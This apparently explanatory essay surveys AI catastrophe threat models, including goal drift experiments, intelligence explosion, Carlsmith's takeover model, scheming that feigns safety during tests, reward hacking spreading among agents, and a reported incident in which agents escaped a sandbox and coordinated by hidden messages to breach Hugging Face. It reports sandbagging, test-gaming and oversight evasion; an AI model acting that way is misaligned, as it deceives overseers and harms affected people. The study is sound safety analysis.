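Researchers measuring goal-directedness have to separate it from ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a model's willingness to use the abilities it has. By this definition, a model lacks goal-directedness if it can do a subtask in isolation but doesn't make full use of that skill within a larger task. Most of the models in the study were not fully goal-directed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns against mistaking inability for a lack of goal-directedness, since an agent that keeps failing may be trying hard at something it can't do. The paper therefore combines tests of an agent's behavior in grid mazes with an examination of the network's internal activity.

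Other experiments test whether agents stick to a goal over time. Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025) found that every agent it evaluated tended to drift from its assigned goal over long tasks when the environment pushed it toward another. Menon, Saebo and colleagues' *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent managed a simulated fund with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to cut emissions instead, and no stock served both aims. When an agent had invested its whole budget, its drift score was the share of that budget in stocks that didn't serve its assigned goal.

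GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from its assigned goal, while the seven newer models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when a newer model took over a fund from GPT-4o-mini and was given the record of the older model's drifting decisions, it often continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Others seemed to recognize the goal but pursued it badly.

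In another test, the researchers replaced the profit goal with an emissions goal partway through. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while a version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. The models that kept pursuing profit may have been continuing the pattern in their record, which Arike and colleagues had identified as the main cause of drift. This explanation is simpler than supposing that they had adopted profit as their own goal.

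These results count against the idea that the language models of 2025 had strong, stable goals of their own. They also fit Soares's expectation that more capable systems will keep to their goals better. Menon and colleagues see risks in both directions, since drift could lead an agent to harmful actions, while an agent that keeps its goal could carry out a deception for longer. The simulations are weak evidence about agents that work for weeks, because they lasted only a few dozen steps and the effect of an inherited record was different in a second setting, a hospital emergency room.

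Agents can also go beyond what their users expected while still pursuing the assigned goal. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and how another OpenAI model found a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. Each model found an unexpected means to an end that people had given it, so neither case is evidence that a model had a goal of its own. However, a threat model in which an AI seeks power as a means to an end requires no more independence than that. Writers who warn of catastrophe selected these cases, so they show that such behavior can happen but can't tell us how often it does.

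## How much generality does each argument for AI catastrophe need?

An AI that seeks power as a means to another end has to take it from people who want to keep it, so it must outperform them at whatever decides the contest. It doesn't have to be the best possible system even at those things, and it can be bad at everything else. Hunters exterminated the great auk, a seabird that swam far better than they did, because boats and clubs mattered more than swimming.

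In a 2017 essay, Chollet describes human intelligence as specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI is that "we have nuclear weapons and octopodes don't", and that a similar gap between AI and people would be a concern whatever it was called. *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* argues that the theorem is compatible with an AI that anyone would call superintelligent.

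The comparison can also favor people, because an AI would face armies, laboratories and other AI systems, and its opponents would start out in control of the computers it runs on. A threat model therefore has to specify which skills would decide the outcome and how an AI could surpass all this opposition in them.

### Would trade-offs keep a broad system weak?

Hoel's principle is that getting better at one task makes a system worse at others. Suppose a specialist puts one unit of resources into one skill, while a broad system divides its resources equally among 20 skills. With 50 units, the broad system has 2.5 units per skill and beats every specialist, but with 10 units it has only half a unit per skill and loses to all of them. If skills also interfere with one another, the broad system could need far more resources. For example, if the resources needed grew with the square of the number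 of skills, it would take 400 units to match the specialists at all 20. An AI could therefore beat every specialist despite the trade-off, and the trade-off matters less for threat models that require fewer skills.

Yudkowsky uses coin flips to argue that breadth can be cheap. One predictor always expects heads with a probability of 73%. Another uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next flip this probability of heads after M heads and N tails:

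(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for example, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. A standard way to score such predictors is to add up −log₂ of the probability they gave to each actual result, so that lower totals are better. Over 100 flips, the totals are:

| Heads in 100 flips | Always expects 73% heads | Laplace's rule | Always expects 50% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 84 | 87 | 100 |
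| 7 | 179 | 41 | 100 |
| 50 | 117 | 103 | 100 |

Laplace's rule does only slightly worse than the specialist when the specialist's assumption is right, and far better when the coin is very different. Even with a fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, it loses only three points by being flexible. The example refutes the idea that a more general learner must do much worse on each ordinary problem, but the rule has only one number to estimate. Skills such as chemistry and persuasion might compete much more for a system's capacity.

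### An intelligence explosion

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design even better ones.

Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one, designing AI. A machine that was better than people at that and useless at everything else could start the same process.

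In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of the process as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

I is the system's intelligence, O is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R is how hard it is to improve. If the system supplies most of the effort itself, O rises with I. Growth is then exponential if R stays constant, but progress slows if R rises fast enough. Bostrom also pointed out that a system with a superhuman ability to improve its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire others, such as strategy, hacking and persuasion.

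The argument has three steps:

1. AI systems learn to do most or all of the work of AI research.
2. Better AI speeds up the research, which produces better AI, and the process accelerates.
3. The resulting system surpasses people in other fields.

The first two steps require only AI research. The last step requires breadth, which would come from the explosion and isn't needed to start it. The improved system would have to carry its skills into other fields or learn each field separately. The data-processing inequality matters here because faster AI research wouldn't by itself supply facts about other fields that are missing from the system's data.

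### Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet's essay was called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Besides the no-free-lunch theorem, it offered several arguments that don't depend on any theorem.

Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. He compares improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't make the rest of the factory faster. Yudkowsky replies that a learner needs some experience, but not necessarily a lot. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from its rules alone and surpassed all human players within three days. He asks why an AI couldn't overtake human knowledge of scientific reasoning in the same way.

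A computer can tell at once who won a game of Go, but much of science has no such check. AI research falls in between, since a computer can quickly check whether a program runs but not whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

Chollet also argues that if intelligence brought power, the smartest people would already have taken over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, so differences between people are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do. The smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't mean humans can't reach the Moon. This is a strong reply to the claim that human limits are universal, but it doesn't show how much more a larger or faster mind could achieve.

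The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related objection. Nobody knows how to raise a person's IQ from 70 to 100, or even make an animal more intelligent, so he questioned why we should expect an intelligent machine to know how to make itself smarter. Erik Hoel, who discusses the objection in The Intrinsic Perspective, is doubtful about superintelligence but doesn't really accept this argument. Programmers can change, copy and test software more easily than people can rewrite brains.

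Chollet's argument about bottlenecks has held up best. He expects that when one part of a system improves, other parts hold the system back, so self-improving systems make steady progress or level off. Yudkowsky points to the exponential growth of the world economy as a counterexample. But an economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double, so exponential growth can be far too slow to count as an explosion. Yudkowsky also expects bottlenecks to have a large effect, and suggests that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster. The two disagree mainly about the size of the bottlenecks, which no theorem about learners determines.

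### How fast is AI getting better at AI research?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first times skilled people on many tasks, most of them in software, and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form, the model's chance of success is:

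p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 27 hours and β is 1, the model completes half of the tasks that take people 27 hours and 80% of those that take 6.75 hours.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, models would reach a time horizon of 2,000 hours, a working year, in just under two years.

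Two statistical checks complicate that extrapolation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

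METR has also studied AI research more directly, using internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

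A faster pace doesn't guarantee an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links:

- Better AI supplies more research labor.
- More labor increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power for experiments.
- More research effort produces better AI.

Suppose each improvement passes through all three links and leads to another that is r times as large. If r is 0.8, an initial improvement of one unit produces a total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 units before the process dies out. If r is 1.2, the tenth improvement is more than five times as large as the first. Davidson concludes that AI supplies much more research labor than he had thought, but still thinks it plausible that a shortage of computing power will weaken the loop later. He expects full automation of AI research sooner than he used to, but calls an explosion "far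 from inevitable".

### Is AI research one skill or many?

AI research includes programming, running experiments, interpreting results and deciding what to study. If these are all one skill, rapid progress in programming should soon extend to the rest. If they are separate skills, a system could be superhuman at some and still depend on people for others.

Current evidence favors the second view. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically.

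The same unevenness appears in AI companies' own work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such data with benchmark results. He calculates that the length of tasks models can complete 80% of the time is 33 times as long when estimated from benchmarks as in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as in Google's.

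Part of this gap may come from the tasks rather than the models. For example, Naam considers the possibility that some real assignments are impossible. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found that none of six models, including the two with the best overall benchmark scores, met Epoch AI's standard for employees on the organization's own work.

The missing skills are improving too. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

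If human decisions take up a fifth of a research project's time, Gwern's limit on processes that include people implies that AI could speed up the project at most fivefold. That would still be an enormous change, but a runaway process would require AI to take over the decisions as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this to happen soon, forecasting in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

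An intelligence explosion thus requires several skills, but they all belong to one profession. The no-free-lunch theorems give no reason to think that a machine can't combine programming with research judgment, as human researchers do. The greater obstacle is practical. It can take months to find out whether a research decision was good, so a learner gets much less feedback on its judgment than on its code.

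### Takeover by a system that plans

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a detailed case for a different threat model in his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It concerns systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
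- **Agentic planning.** They make and carry out plans based on models of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Those models represent reasonably well what the system could achieve by gaining power over people.

A system doesn't have to excel at every task on Carlsmith's list, let alone at every possible problem. One that was superhuman at hacking and persuasion but poor at biology could still qualify.

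Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming that the earlier steps had occurred:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
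5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. This is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Limits on generality matter mainly for the first and fifth steps. A system could cause a trillion dollars of damage through a single skill, such as hacking, but permanently defeating humanity would probably take several. Halving Carlsmith's probability for the fifth step would lower his original total from about 5% to 2.6%. To bring the total below one in a thousand through that step alone, its probability would have to fall from 40% to less than 0.8%. Justifying that drop would take strong evidence that AI systems can't combine the relevant skills, and the no-free-lunch theorems don't provide it.

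Transfer is a more serious difficulty. Developers don't train systems to take over the world, so a system would have to adapt what it learned elsewhere. Many parts of a takeover would be familiar, such as finding software flaws, moving money and writing convincing messages, but combining them against opponents who notice and respond would be less so.

The formal result that planning is intractable matters only if some step of the takeover is a hard case. Richens and colleagues proved a link between long-term competence and accurate prediction, which also matters because opponents can deliberately mislead the system. But opponents can also mislead human conspirators, who have sometimes seized power anyway.

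### Pretending to be safe

A misaligned system might behave well during training because it expects this to give it more power later, a possibility Carlsmith examined in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. Such a system must understand that it is in training and know what its trainers reward. It also needs a goal that extends beyond the current training task, and it must conclude that behaving well will help it gain power.

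None of this requires much breadth. The system needs to know about AI training, which its own training text may describe at length, and to reason about consequences. A system that worked only on AI research could know more about these things than one that also practiced medicine and law. In a 2024 experiment, the safety group Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a document suggesting that a high arithmetic score would lead developers to remove its skill at arithmetic. The model then got many more multiplication problems wrong. The experiment shows that adjusting a test score strategically doesn't require superhuman generality, though it doesn't show that the model had a long-term goal of its own.

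The difficult part is recognizing when it is safe to stop pretending. If tests and real situations are equally common, the highest possible accuracy at telling them apart is

(1 + D) / 2

D measures how different the two kinds of situation look to the system, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If D is 0, no system can do better than a coin flip, however intelligent it is. If D is 0.1, the limit is 55%.

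This limit applies to every learner, but it offers less protection than the low accuracy suggests. Suppose 1% of real situations contain a clue that no test contains, and the other 99% look exactly like tests. D is then 0.01, and the best accuracy is only 50.5%. But a system that misbehaves only when it sees the clue will never misbehave in a test. Developers therefore need to prevent even rare clues, which is much harder than making most tests realistic.

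Feigning good behavior would let a dangerous system get past its developers' checks, but the system would still need the means to do serious harm. How often training produces goals that would motivate this pretense is also a separate question from how general the system is.

### Technologies nobody has thought of

Of the four arguments, the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) needs the most generality. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would pursue goals nobody intended and would find ways to defeat humanity that people can't foresee, possibly through technologies that rely on undiscovered facts. They compare humanity to the Aztecs, who couldn't have anticipated the guns on the Spanish ships.

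Yudkowsky used an earlier form of the argument in his reply to Chollet. People in 1517 wouldn't have recognized the design for a modern air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know how the pressure of a gas relates to its temperature. People today may similarly be unable to recognize the plans of a much more capable AI, even if they could read them in advance.

The example is good evidence that unfamiliar strategies exist, but weaker evidence that an AI could find one by thinking alone, because people learned how gases behave by measuring them. The data-processing inequality applies here too. If a decisive technology depends on a fact that existing data contain no information about, the AI has to run experiments, which take time and equipment and might attract attention.

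Yudkowsky would probably answer that existing data contain far more than people have noticed. Protein research supports both sides. In 2017 he imagined an AI that could design proteins to order and use them to build molecular machinery, without depending on the rest of the economy. Since then, AlphaFold has found regularities in protein structures that people had missed, and researchers have used AI to design many new proteins. But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had determined over decades of laboratory work, and designing a protein has turned out to be very far from building machinery that can supply and copy itself.

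The technology might also have to work without a full rehearsal. If a plan has 10 untested steps and each has a 90% chance of working, the whole plan has a 35% chance. With 20 such steps, the chance falls to 12%. An AI could improve these odds by secretly testing parts of the plan or preparing alternatives, but each test would give people another opportunity to notice.

Yudkowsky has often replied to demands for a specific plan with an analogy to chess. An amateur playing a grandmaster can confidently expect to lose without being able to predict the winning moves. This confidence is reasonable because grandmasters have beaten amateurs many times at the same game. Nobody has a comparable record for contests between superintelligent AI and humanity. The nearest substitute is the history of conflicts between technologically unequal human societies, in which the stronger side usually arrived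 with weapons it had already built and tested.

### Comparing the four arguments

| Threat model | Skills needed | Transfer to new situations | Formal limits that affect a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | All the main skills of AI research | Moderate within AI research, large when the system moves into other fields | Computation can't replace missing data about other fields |
| Takeover by a planning system | Planning, strategic awareness and superhuman skill at some tasks that confer power | Moderate to large, because opponents respond | Some planning problems are intractable, and long-term success requires accurate prediction |
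| Feigned good behavior | Knowledge of AI training and the ability to plan around it | Small, except for recognizing when oversight has ended | No system can distinguish tests from real situations that look identical to it |
| Unknown decisive technologies | Science and engineering far beyond the human level | Very large, with few chances to test | Computation can't reveal facts missing from the data, and some simulations may be intractable |

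None of the four arguments requires universal generality. But the limits on what a system can learn from its data weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument the most, because it relies on the AI succeeding far outside anything it has been able to test. These limits also weaken the last step of the intelligence explosion argument, since an AI could become extremely good at AI research and still need time and experiments to master biology or politics.

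These limits count more against Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty than against the possibility they describe. A superintelligence might not need new kinds of technology if it could use existing ones, such as engineered viruses, better than people could defend against them. The argument would then require much less generalization beyond what is already known, and would be more like Carlsmith's.

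## Which dangers remain if every AI system is confined to a domain?

Suppose the critics are right, and no AI system can be good at more than one bounded field. One system designs proteins, another finds flaws in software and a third writes advertisements. If a takeover requires several unrelated skills, none of these systems could achieve it alone. But the people who use them have broad skills, and the systems can work together.

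### People can supply the missing breadth

Someone planning an attack could still use a protein-design program, even though the program can't plan one itself. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2023 that chatbots and specialized biological tools create different dangers. A chatbot can teach beginners, so it mainly increases the number of people who could cause harm. A specialized tool is of little use to a beginner, but it could increase the worst harm an expert could do. Confining AI to domains would therefore reduce the danger from beginners more than the danger from experts.

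*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, concluded that existing specialized tools could design simple biological molecules, including toxins, but not a new virus from scratch. Anyone with a harmful design would still have to make it in a laboratory. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported working viruses whose genomes a specialized AI model had generated. This result shows that the field can advance quickly without a general system, though it doesn't overturn the Academies' conclusion, because the viruses infect only bacteria and the researchers used a well-known virus as their template.

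In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological AI tools and placed 13 in their category of greatest concern. About three-fifths of these were fully open, so their developers can't withdraw them. Defenses can improve too. Researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that some of the software that screens DNA orders missed AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

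In software security, the same skill serves attackers and defenders. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated security systems. The systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, and they also found 18 real flaws. They had one narrow job, though they used general language models to do it. Three months later, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent to attack about 30 organizations, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded.

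If an attacker and a defender use the same tool, they will probably miss many of the same flaws. The outcome then depends largely on who searches first and how quickly users install the repairs. If a hospital takes six months to install an update, attackers can use the flaw it fixes during that time.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that developers can't prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because the harm often comes from how an attacker combines individually harmless tasks. A model that writes a persuasive email, for example, has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They prefer defenses outside the model, such as email filters and the screening of orders for biological materials. Their argument applies at least as strongly to a domain-confined system, which has even less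 information about its user's aims.

### Can specialists add up to a generalist?

Like Drexler, Goldfeder and colleagues expect people to combine specialists into larger systems. Someone or something then has to coordinate the work. A person could do this. A program could do it too, but it would need enough breadth to know what each specialist can do and whether the results fit together. Coordination can require much less knowledge than the work itself, which weakens the objection a critic could raise that no program will have enough breadth. A building contractor, for example, can manage electricians and plumbers without being able to do either job.

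Combining systems makes them harder to check. A reviewer who tests ten specialists separately hasn't tested any of the 1,013 possible combinations of two or more. With 30 specialists, there are more than a billion combinations. Engineers can avoid most of these combinations by allowing only a few connections, but they would give up some of the flexibility that makes the collection useful.

Bad behavior can also spread from one system to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six commercial models. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. They had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

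In some experiments, the agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. The figures below are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and come from several experiments.

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Teammates' work, all of it honest | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

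Agents could start cheating without any example to copy. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the single agents that received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

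Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the latest programs of six neighbors, but the programs weren't labeled as accepted or rejected by the system. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. In small teams, however, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

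Agents may have treated acceptance as permission, since they copied the same cheat much more often when the record labeled it accepted. They may also have learned a method from the record, since no honest program could pass the faulty test and a teammate's cheat was the only working example. This second explanation would explain why so many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected.

The results varied by model and problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On the second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

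These experiments are only partial evidence about specialists, because all the agents were general models working on programming, and in most experiments they were copies of the same model. A protein-design system couldn't use another system's trick for passing a software test, but it could still pass on a faulty result that other systems accept. Specialists within one field could also copy one another directly.

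The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating in one narrow field, writing computer-checked proofs. One agent found it could make an unproved statement trivially true by redefining the symbols in the theorem. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick while looking for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. These agents were probably general models too, but the cheat required only skill with the proof language.

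### Did the Hugging Face break-in need a general agent?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates the entry to July 9. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board and that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening.

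The agents were trying to complete security tests, including one that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that two models took part and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI found evidence that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behavior that led to the break-in.

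Yann LeCun blames such incidents on bad containment. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes an interview in which he called them "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to isolate them were "leaky and horribly designed".

CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. The two explanations are compatible, because an insecure sandbox explains how the agents got out but not why they then attacked another company. LeCun is right that the agents were pursuing an assigned task, but nobody had asked them to pursue it that way.

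The models involved were general, so the incident doesn't prove that a narrow system could have done the same. But apart from exchanging written messages, nearly all the skills the attack required belong to software security. Knowledge of medicine, law or chess would have been of little use. Skill at programming and communication may still depend on broad training, which researchers could test by comparing a general model with one trained only on code and technical writing.

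It's also unclear how much the agents influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that an agent probably wouldn't have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have helped agents that were already misbehaving more than it corrupted well-behaved ones.

If LeCun is right about the cause, protecting people from agents like these depends on good containment. Limits on their generality didn't prevent the break-in, and a narrower security agent in the same sandbox could have escaped the same way.

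### Losing influence without a takeover

Some threat models involve no break-in and no single dangerous system. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes one that starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A company can learn by trial and error how to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but it can't learn that way how to help the person work out whether the candidate would be good for society, because no quick measurement shows whether the help worked.

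Machine learning widens this gap because it makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. A police force might start by using AI to reduce reported crime. At first, reports fall because there is less crime. Later, the system may discourage people from reporting crime because that is easier than preventing it. People can correct the measure for a while, but Christiano expects the corrections to become too complicated for them and to need automation too, with their own measurable targets. People would gradually lose the ability to steer society, perhaps without ever agreeing that something had gone wrong.

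This part of the argument needs very little generality. One system could handle policing, another advertising and another investment, each pursuing its own target. Christiano also raises the more dangerous possibility that training will produce systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to gain it. He thinks this concern applies whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or is spread across "a whole economy of interacting agents".

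Kulveit and colleagues named a related process "gradual disempowerment" in 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they contrast it with a sudden loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As machines outcompete people in labor, decision-making, art and even companionship, institutions lose that reason to serve people, even if no AI seeks power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) follows one version to the point where people displaced from paid work by AI can no longer afford what they need to survive.

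Confining AI systems to domains could slow this process if it left gaps. Suppose a company needs 20 kinds of work and machines can do 19 of them. The people who do the last kind can still stop production, so they keep some bargaining power, perhaps more than before. Disempowerment through the economy therefore requires specialized systems that together cover nearly all kinds of work. But some gaps would protect people more than others. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police officers who would obey them. A government with machines for those two jobs could ignore a general strike more easily, even if people still did most other work.

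Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to adapt. They think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, and that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI. Their main example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo became the leader, while Cruise took more risks and lost its license. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that harm arises when people put AI to use, so companies, regulators and voters have many opportunities to intervene.

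This works best when harm is easy to see and trace. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it worked less well for social media, because it's hard to prove that a recommendation system caused a social problem, and regulators were slow to act. A gradual loss of influence would be more like the harms of social media than like a car crash. They consider such systemic risks extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although automated armies could remove one of governments' strongest reasons to listen to their citizens.

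The disagreement depends largely on whether people will still be able to notice and correct mistakes once AI does much of that work. *Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual scenarios also assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. None of this depends on whether one machine can master every field.

### Keeping AI narrow on purpose

Unlike critics of the warnings, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) thinks general agents can exist, and he wants governments to stop companies from building them. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A system that answers difficult questions on any subject but takes no actions is general and intelligent but not autonomous. Aguirre considers both much easier to manage than a system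 with all three properties.

Under this plan, developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if nobody could show they were careless. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control. Governments would also license the more capable systems and limit the computation behind any AI output to 10²⁷ operations, counting both training and use.

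The computing limit would do little about dangerous specialist systems. By Aguirre's figures, training AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, about a hundred-thousandth as many as GPT-4. A developer could therefore use five million times as much computation as AlphaFold took and stay within the limit. Aguirre accepts that narrow systems aren't always safe, and writes that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules "even if narrow and passive".

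A fixed limit would also weaken over time. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the computation needed for the strongest AI systems fell at the same rate, a level of performance that takes nearly 100 times the limit today would fit within it after five years. Aguirre recognizes this and expects that governments may have to lower the limit or regulate capabilities directly.

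Keeping the three properties separate is harder. Aguirre concedes that pushing one very far tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Even a narrow job can require broad knowledge. A self-driving car has to deal with a child chasing a ball, a police officer's gestures and a mattress on the road, so developers may need to make it more general to make it safe.

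Aguirre would allow people to combine specialist AI systems into one that is general and highly capable as a whole, provided that it remains strictly under human control. Much of the safety would then come from that control. Aguirre hopes to support it with mathematical proofs, for example a proof that a person can always shut the system down. Such proofs exist for short programs and simple properties, but not yet for a large collection of AI systems.

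If the plan worked, it would greatly reduce the danger of a takeover by one system with many skills. People who want to do harm but lack expertise would also lose access to a system that could teach them any subject at an expert level. Experts could still misuse narrow tools, and societies could still hand over one function after another to specialized systems. A system confined to AI research would be especially dangerous because it could help someone build the general agent that the rules forbid. Aguirre would therefore also ban AI that can improve itself autonomously, however narrow it is.

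## Do the same limits make AI systems harder to align?

Confining an AI system to one field limits what it can do but doesn't determine what it will try to do there. Aligning a system means getting it to pursue the aims its developers intend, and developers do this mainly through training. But two systems can behave identically throughout training and then pursue different goals, just as the sequence 1, 2, 4 can continue with either 8 or 7. The need for an inductive bias, which critics cite against warnings about general agents, is therefore also a problem for anyone trying to make an agent safe.

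### The agent that ran past the coin

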